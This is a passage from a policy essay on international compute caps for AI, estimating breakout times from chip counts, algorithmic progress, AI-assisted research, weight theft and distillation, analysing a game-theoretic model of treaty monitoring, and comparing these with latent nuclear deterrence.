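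A limit on processing speed would slow a state that tried to exceed the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four strict proposals. The two most permissive, by Miotti and by Aguirre, cap training at 10^27 FLOP and also cap speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. A cluster at Miotti's speed limit would have the power of roughly 10,000 H100s. It would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, even if no chip were ever idle, and more than thirty for a run ten times larger. A state could still break out by joining several clusters together, so the speed limit only works if inspectors can prevent this.

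### The chip arithmetic

A state with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the compute that the MIRI draft allows, in 117 days, or just under 17 weeks. This assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, close to the week that Scher and colleagues give. The state has 6,250 times as many chips but needs 100,000 times as many FLOP, so its run takes 16 times as long.

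Now take a late entrant with 2,000 of the same chips:

| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap) | 2.8 hours | 6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 8 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 19 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 17 weeks | 16 years |

Both states are at the cap, and each can train the largest permitted model in under a week. But the late entrant's chips would wear out long before it finished a run of 10^27 FLOP, a difference that an observer who compared only the two states' models could miss. Each column is a schedule of the kind Schelling proposed, and a rival can learn far more from it than from the fact that both states are at the cap.

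The times in the table are rough. They would double with 16-bit arithmetic, which developers also use, and a very large cluster may lose more time to faults than a small one. But 100,000 chips are only about half a percent of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. A state that could use a million H100s to train one model would perform 10^27 operations in 12 days.

### Chips, buildings and preparation

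The table also assumes that the chips are in one place, with power and fast connections. A late entrant that wanted a much larger model would do better to buy chips than to wait 16 years. At 2025 prices, another 98,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion, which many governments could afford.

It would then have to build a data centre to house them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Including the training run, the late entrant's breakout time would be between eight and sixteen months. Finke uses the same figures to recommend that a state give four months' notice before leaving a treaty, so that the others have time to stay ahead of a country that has just begun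 to build.

Eight months is probably too fast for most late entrants, since the world's most experienced builders set these records. The state would also need a seller for the chips. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body must approve every transfer, so the state would have to smuggle the chips or buy them from outside the treaty. This is possible. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. But smuggling 98,000 chips could easily take longer than the construction.

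A leading state already has the chips and the buildings. If the treaty had slowed the connections between its chips, the state would have to replace the cabling, because training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. No one has done this to a data centre that inspectors had restricted, but it seems likely to take weeks or months rather than years, since the state would have built such networks before.

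The state would then have to prepare the training run. Developers usually test a design at smaller scale before committing a whole cluster to it, and large runs can fail in ways that small ones don't. The leading states have firms that trained well above 10^24 FLOP before any treaty existed, while a late entrant might never have trained anything larger than the cap. Countries with similar nuclear technology have progressed at very different speeds, and experience could matter as much as chips in exceeding a compute cap.

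Much of the preparation could also happen before the breakout starts. A state at the cap can legally collect data, write the training code and test it on small models, much as a government can design a warhead in advance. If the state did all of this first, the breakout would take little longer than the training run.

### Better algorithms

The comparison with enrichment works fairly well so far, but it starts to fail as time passes under the cap. A uranium bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms whether a state breaks out this year or in five years, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year, which is at the cautious end of the range Barnett collected. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, a state that needed 25 kilograms this year would need about 8 next year and less than 3 the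 year after.

Forbidden runs would therefore get shorter. After two years at this rate, a state could match a 10^27 FLOP run done today with a ninth of the operations. The state with 100,000 chips would need 13 days instead of 17 weeks, and the late entrant less than two years instead of 16.

Models trained within the cap would also improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at the cap would match one trained today with 10^27 FLOP after a little over six years. At the top of Barnett's range, a sixtyfold gain each year, it would take 20 months. Neither case would violate the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators should be able to revise the threshold quickly for this reason. But states would still know the better algorithms after the threshold was lowered, so a state that then broke out would still need only the shorter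 run.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another innovation of this size could come with little warning. If one state found it and kept it secret, other states would overestimate that state's breakout time.

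This research doesn't necessarily need large runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If the gains compound, the whole improvement would have taken around 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's time. Some of the gain may come from using the chips better rather than needing fewer operations, and methods that help a small model don't always help a large one. Still, a state could run thousands of such experiments far below any proposed cap.

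Past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate what would happen under a cap, because developers achieved them while training larger and larger models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much of this progress depends on algorithms that only emerge at new scales, in which case it might be much slower if the scale of training could not increase. This would make a cap more effective while it lasted, but the first state to exceed the cap could then have several years of such improvements available to it.

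The MIRI draft would also ban the research. A ban would probably slow the research, but verifying compliance is harder than counting chips, because the experiments are small and what they produce is ideas.

### Models that help to build their successors

A trained model can also do research, and there is now good evidence that this speeds up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much of the company's research AI performs. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them by type. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far each type was automated.

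On this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. One weakness of these figures is that Claude did the rating. They also measure how much of the work AI does, and a company could automate a quarter of its research without getting results much faster.

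METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that the rate of improvement was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The twofold estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. That index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers.

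METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark calculation better than the reasons for the acceleration.

If a breakout needs research that would have taken a year at the old pace, that research takes six months at twice the pace and between four and nine months over METR's range. If it produces models that are better at research, the remaining work goes faster still. The last stage of uranium enrichment is also short, because nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done by 60%. But centrifuges run at the same speed throughout, so inspectors can calculate the time in advance. AI research may speed up during the breakout, and an estimate based on its current speed would then be too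 long.

How much research can accelerate depends on what else limits it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for the choice of a research direction.

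Davidson asks whether the feedback could keep accelerating with compute held fixed, which is closer to the situation under a cap. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back almost immediately, but that it could still do so later. A cap per run leaves the chips free for experiments, so it would do little to bring this shortage forward. It would hold research back in this way only for algorithms that need scale.

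A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also leave in place the models that are already speeding up research. Companies trained the leading ones with far more compute than that, but the MIRI draft lets people keep running models that predate the treaty. The draft's research ban would make it illegal to use them to develop better AI. A state that had decided to break out would ignore the ban and have these models available from the start.

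### Copying and distillation

A state could also get a forbidden model without training one. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. If a spy or an employee copied the weights, the recipient would break out within hours or days, however few chips it had for training. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with nuclear transfers, which involve moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders and which other governments are relatively likely to notice.

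Spies and the black market have spread nuclear weapon designs too, but anyone who stole a design still had to obtain fissile material, whereas stolen model weights are the finished product. The original owner also keeps a copy of the weights.

Distillation is slower and doesn't require a theft. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute than the original training took. A state could therefore use a run below the cap to approach the ability of a model trained above it. The treaty could forbid the practice. The MIRI draft gives inspectors access to the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they might recognise another model's answers there, but they would not see the data for smaller runs.

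Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a follower catch up but doesn't obviously help it overtake. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly assumes that a follower gains less from the spread of knowledge as the gap closes. While every state complied, the strongest models available to copy would be those from before the treaty. But once one state broke out and trained a much stronger model, every other state that could steal it, or get enough access to distil it, would be close to having one too.

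Breakout time is harder to assign to a single state for AI than for nuclear weapons. Iran's nuclear breakout time depended on its own centrifuges and uranium. A late entrant with 2,000 chips might need 16 years to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, but only a few days to steal one if a better-equipped state had trained it first and guarded it badly.

### What a breakout would lead to

All of these times end with a trained model of a certain size, but such a model isn't a weapon, and some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether for this reason. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary ("you either have them or you don't") and that even the oldest and crudest bomb has enormous consequences for international politics. They think AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity, where performance matters rather than possession. They add that if cheaper open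 models are good enough for most commercial and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile advanced chips.

Klyman and Piliero make the related objection that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. AI has no such line, since the same model that helps a chemist design a drug might help someone else make a neurotoxin. They also think the advantages of better AI don't level off, whereas a second thousand warheads adds little to the first.

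The objection is strongest against a low cap. A run of 2×10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, and a state with 100,000 chips could complete it in under six hours. But many public models already exceed that cap, so the extra compute would probably give the state nothing it couldn't download. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and that they chose a figure low enough to leave a margin.

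But Klyman and Piliero exaggerate how sharp the nuclear line is. Japan separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, and the Netherlands enriches uranium for sale. The Iran deal's limits of 3.67% enrichment and 300 kilograms matched no physical threshold, but they kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A limit can be useful even if it isn't the point at which something becomes dangerous, as long as we know how far away that point is.

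The calculation of Iran's breakout time had a known endpoint of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but no one can say how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model. A state at the cap therefore has two breakout times. The time to exceed the FLOP limit is short and easy to calculate. Other states would care about the time to acquire a dangerous ability, which might be a few months or many years.

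One reply to the critics is to draw the line at the automation of AI research. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven. If AI systems could do the research without people, each generation could build the next, and the first state to get there might quickly pull ahead of the rest. That would be a more natural line than any number of operations.

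Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, and it is at least specific enough to test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than more compute or other inputs, is the cause.

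The test has been hard to apply. In autumn 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from METR's report that the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These people had good access to one company that was cooperating with them. Treaty inspectors would have to settle the same question about a rival government that might not want them to succeed.

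If Cotra is right, at least one company has already crossed a version of this line, with models that a treaty capping new training would leave in place. Governments could set the line higher, for example at research with no human involvement, which Anthropic's own figures suggest AI had not reached in August 2026. But that would leave a smaller gap between what is permitted and what is dangerous, and research would be speeding up as AI approached the line.

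Another reply is to define the line by a particular dangerous ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. This comes closest to the nuclear case, because the ability is what other states fear, and testers can look for it in a finished model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doesn't treat such tests as sufficient for the main trigger for a pause, since they can miss unknown risks, but proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold over time. Like the Iran deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium, the cap would then restrict inputs to keep a state some distance from the ability.

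The distance would still be an estimate, and a breakout would test it. A government that builds a uranium bomb knows roughly how much material it needs before it starts, but one that trains a model with a thousand times the permitted compute would learn what the model can do only during or after training. It might find that it had taken the risk for a modest improvement, or that a much smaller violation would have been enough.

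## How the time to respond shrinks while a cap is in force

The breakout times in the last section apply to a single date. They would fall during an agreement, because a cap on each training run lets states keep collecting chips. Other states care most about the response window, which is the part of the breakout time that remains after they detect the breakout. If the breakout time keeps falling, the window eventually becomes too short for them to respond.

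In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models this process for two rival countries. He uses the setting of Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project presents as a scenario in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Gan asks whether either country would have time to react if the other secretly broke the pause.

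### The leader and the follower

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Its speed is:

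dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which has a basic speed a and accelerates by the factor e^(γt) as the country adds chips. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) accounts for better models speeding up research, by a factor of ten over the whole scale. The second term is diffusion. By copying the leader, the follower closes a fixed fraction δ, about 10.6%, of the remaining gap each month. This term drops out once the follower catches up.

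Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that doing research twice as fast takes four times the compute. Research capacity therefore doubles every year.

Now suppose the leader stops and the follower carries on. The follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. At first 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, but diffusion slows as the gap closes, and with half the gap left it adds half as much each month. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

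The twelve months, however, is an input to the model, not a finding. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the group put together in about a week. The group judged that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the diffusion rate and the follower's research speed to fit these judgements, so the equation shows how both judgements could be true but isn't evidence that they are. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain only around six months.

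### What changes when both countries pause

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep accumulating chips. After 24 months each has sixteen times as much compute and, on Gan's assumptions, four times the research capacity. A follower that secretly restarted then would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The time falls by about half rather than to a quarter because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion. Gan concludes that the visible lead, which has not changed, is a poor guide to how much time the leader has.

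Gan counts the response window from the day the secret work begins, so it includes the time inspectors take to detect the work. The window equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which is assumed to be zero in the main example. Because the catch-up time shrinks during the pause, a detection standard that works at the start can fail later. If inspectors reliably found a secret programme within ten months, the leader would be safe against one that began on the first day of the pause. If the programme began a year later, the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and a discovery at ten months would come too late.

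### How much monitoring the agreement can afford

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to such a pause voluntarily. Each can comply or secretly advance, with these payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the risk of an AI catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A joint pause gives each country a higher payoff than a race (2.5 against 1.0), but a country does better still by advancing while the other pauses. Without monitoring, both would therefore race.

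Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a secret programme can restart its own, leaving the cheater with only the 1.0 of an open race. The threat to restart is believable in this example, since the other country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32%. At that point, the expected value of cheating, which yields 3.2 if undiscovered and 1.0 if discovered, equals the 2.5 from complying.

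Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month that it would uncover a secret programme. For a window of w months, deterrence requires:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

At the start, the window w is 12 months, so an m of 0.0319 findings a month is enough to deter cheating. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 for each unit of m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The m needed to deter cheating reaches that maximum when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. With any shorter window, each country would lose more from the necessary monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

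| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff falls below 1.0, which is what each government would get from a race. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would prefer to race.

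Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan models. By then, a secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, no agreement can start. Cooperation also depends on how quickly the leader can respond, and it ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart.

The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors. This would make cooperation safer and so more valuable, though it wouldn't slow a breakout. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game reduces the critical window to 5.44 months and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

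Deterrence is a weak guarantee here, because a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. That level would deter only a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does. To hold the chance of success below 10%, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, roughly three and a half times the most that either would pay for.

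### A follower with as much compute as the leader

The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would give, and it relies on diffusion for the rest. Gan also tries stronger followers, all of them still six months behind in capability:

| Own research equals that of this share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
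|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never starts |

If a compute cap lets a follower catch up to the leader's compute, the follower closes the same gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's prices, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. At half the price, the agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

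The first row also looks generous for the United States and China. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Plan A assumes that China has a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal and more than half as much by 2040. If Chinese researchers used their chips as well as American researchers used theirs, China would start between the second and third rows and end past the fourth. Plan A would then narrow the gap between the two countries in the way that makes Gan's agreement fail.

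Late entrants at a compute cap may also have caught up in capability. If both countries' AI models are equally good, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, leaving the other no time to respond. Gan therefore asks instead how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a country has to cover the whole scale to win, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

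States with equal models can still have unequal compute, though. The late entrant with 2,000 chips in the last section could train the same permitted models as a state with 100,000. If Gan's formula is extended to a country with a fiftieth of its rival's compute, the late entrant would need about 36 months to gain a lead that takes the better-equipped country twelve. By this formula, reaching the cap shortens the time to respond much less if the late entrant remains far behind in chips.

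Equality also has an advantage, because Gan finds that the country with less to gain from cooperating is more tempted to cheat. If the leader could expect 55% of control after an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. A follower that caught up might have a larger stake in the agreement, but it could also break out faster. The model treats these effects separately, so it can't show which would be larger.

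### How far the dates can be trusted

Gan describes the dates, including month 18.9, as conditional on the inputs, and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The catastrophe risks in the game are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race carries an 80% risk and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk. With those figures in the game, the leader would at first rather tolerate a breakout than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. In a version with lower risks, where development at full speed carries a 25% risk, the agreement fails almost immediately, because a race is less dangerous and a pause is less valuable.

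The finding that the response window shrinks is more robust. It follows from growing compute and a fixed gap, and it holds in every case Gan tries that has a window to begin with. Doubling the time full-speed development takes, from 18 to 36 months, barely changes the result (month 19.1).

It is less clear that being overtaken would matter so much. In the main example, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the leader. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore a disaster for the leader only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for coercion or an attack.

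Gan also assumes that the price of monitoring stays the same, which seems optimistic. As compute accumulates, a secret programme takes up a smaller share of it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a developer starting a year late could follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, similarly argues that inspectors have to account for a growing share of all compute to rule out a secret project of a given size. Better verification technology could offset this, but nobody knows by how much.

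The model includes only two countries and a single round of decisions. Real governments could renew the agreement repeatedly, which might make cooperation easier, or react to a false alarm, which might end it. Adding more states is a separate problem.

A cap on each training run is also looser than the pause Gan models. The permitted models would keep improving as algorithms got better, and a follower below the cap could lawfully close the gap. The time to respond could then shrink both because the follower had more chips and because it had less distance to cover.

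### If chip production is capped too

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay the same, and it might lengthen as old chips wore out.

A limit on chip production looks feasible for now. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip plants to enforce a maximum output, or shutting plants down and confirming the closures through satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to halt production. They also think no one can currently build a secret plant for frontier chips, because such a plant is too large and complex.

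Even slower compute growth would make a large difference. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails when compute has grown about ninefold, which takes 18.9 months because Gan assumes compute grows fourfold each year. Plan A has compute growing about fivefold a year until 2033, but Forethought quotes growth of only roughly 26% to 100% a year for 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, ninefold growth takes between four and five years, nearly the length of Plan A's pause. The slower growth helps only if the follower is as weak as in Gan's example, which it probably wouldn't be under Plan A.

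Plan A lets compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends this by arguing that governments can physically guard chips, while algorithms leak to secret projects, and that plentiful compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought worries about what happens if the deal collapses. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster, whereas in Gan's model it makes research only about three times faster. On those figures, a burst of progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks by 2033.

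The 2015 Iran deal kept the country's breakout time at about a year through limits on centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors checked. If the deal had limited only the uranium and let the number of centrifuges double every six months, as Gan assumes for compute, Iran would have had sixteen times as many centrifuges after two years. Its breakout time would then have been about three weeks, even with no more uranium in storage. A compute cap that does not limit chips is more like this hypothetical deal than the real one.

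The actual deal also specified the type of centrifuge. With the same number of newer machines, each doing five units of separative work a year, Iran would have needed only about two months. The nearest equivalent for AI is better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, two years of progress would have the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute. That would use up Gan's window in about 24 months instead of 18.9, without any new chips.

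Algorithms might not improve that fast if chip numbers stood still. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A limit on chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. But the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out from the start AI improving itself through software alone. If AI can improve itself that way, capping chip production would leave more time to respond than having no cap, but that time would still shrink.

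## What a state gains from being close to a capability it does not hold

If a state could break out before its rivals had time to respond, it might use their fear to get something from them. The second premise of the argument about compute caps is that other states know how close a threshold state is and act on that knowledge. Political scientists study the nuclear version of this as latent, or weaponless, deterrence, in which a state discourages an adversary with the prospect of building a weapon it does not yet have.

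In 1977 General Kukoč warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, an unusually open example of a threat based on weapons a state had yet to build. He added that a third world war would follow, but that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* starts from this warning and develops a theory of when such threats work. Any deterrent threat needs the means to hurt the other side, some chance that the threatener will use them, and a believable promise to hold back if the other side complies. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, but perhaps nobody was planning to, so this is weak evidence that the warning worked.

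### Three ways to deter without a weapon

Fuhrmann describes three mechanisms, which differ in what the adversary has to fear and how soon:

| Mechanism | What the adversary fears | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to build ("deterrence by proliferation") | The state will own nuclear weapons | Once it has built them |
| Delayed attack | The state will build a bomb and use it | Once it has built one |
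| Doubt | The state may already have a bomb and use it | Possibly at once |

A threat to build nuclear weapons can work because a nuclear-armed opponent is harder to attack and may take more risks. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that if Israel built nuclear weapons, Egypt would get them too, whatever it took. Israel is widely thought to have assembled its first bomb in 1967 despite the threat, and Egypt never built one.

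A delayed attack is conceivable because some wars last long enough for a state to build a bomb during them. The first serious American attempt to use nuclear threats in the Vietnam War came in October 1969, about four years after American combat forces entered the war. China or North Korea might therefore be wary of a long war with Japan, even though Japan could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon at the start.

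If an adversary suspects that a state already has a bomb, it can't count on a delay before the state could use one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device, but this doubt did not stop the coalition from attacking. Fuhrmann (2025) gives a more promising case in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was a 50-50 chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, and this estimate may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994.

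### Why these threats often fail

Delay is the main difficulty. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to consider a bomb that doesn't exist yet, or may expect to win the war or destroy the nuclear plants before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear state today could build a bomb in the few days that a quick conquest might leave it. Leaders may also care less about a punishment years later, when someone else may be in office. This weakens a threat to build a bomb more than a threat to use one, since a nuclear strike would be terrible even if it came a year late.

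Carrying out the threat is also expensive. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, according to a Brookings Institution analysis that Fuhrmann cites. A first bomb would cost far less than a superpower's arsenal, but the state that built it could face sanctions and lose the support of its allies. It could also carry out the threat only once, because countries rarely give up nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only country that has fully dismantled bombs it built itself.

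The threat may also backfire if a rival bombs the plants or hurries to build its own weapons first. This danger is greatest for a state that relies on doubt, because it has to suggest that it might already have a bomb.

### When they might succeed

Fuhrmann argues that three conditions improve the odds: a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, high stakes and visible restraint.

The plant shortens the delay. It also shows that the state is serious, because developing one costs money and can anger other governments. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador in Seoul wanted to make clear that the whole range of its security and political relations with the United States was at risk. A state making an empty threat would be unlikely to spend the money and take that risk.

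High stakes make a state's threat to build a bomb believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, no one would have expected Japan to build a bomb in response. But during the Falklands War of 1982, US National Security Council staff thought a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability. Argentina lost and still didn't build a bomb, so even high stakes don't guarantee that a state will build one.

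Restraint means convincing others that the state will stay non-nuclear unless someone provokes it. Otherwise, a threat to build the bomb has no effect, because the adversary expects the state to build it anyway. A state can show restraint by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, complying with it and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. But restraint weakens doubt, since a state that proves it has no bomb can't also keep its rivals unsure whether it has one.

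The Yugoslav warning was weak by these standards. An invasion would have been a good enough reason to want a bomb, but the country had only its laboratory-scale plant. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few foreign observers think any of them is rushing to build a bomb.

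### Does latency deter?

Many officials have believed that nuclear latency gives a state bargaining power or deters attacks. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 stated that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and Spanish officials in the 1980s thought their nuclear plants deterred countries in North Africa. In 2005 the former Iranian president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it was foolhardy. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025. These statements show that governments try to use latency, but officials have an interest in sounding confident when they make them.

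Statistical studies disagree. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined whether one country started a militarised dispute with another, using pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000. A dispute was nearly 40% less likely if the potential target had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant but no bomb, with the other variables held at their averages. The result held when they controlled for which countries were pursuing weapons. They describe it as a preliminary correlation that may not be causal.

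Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), found no such protection and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In their data, latent states were just as likely as others to be the targets of violent disputes, and no more successful at compelling other states to change their behaviour. They were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes.

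The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted militarised disputes of all kinds, which can be as minor as an airspace violation, while Mehta and Whitlark counted violent ones. Their results fit poorly with the theory, which predicts that latency should deter serious attacks better than minor incidents. But violent disputes are rarer, so an effect on them would be harder to detect.

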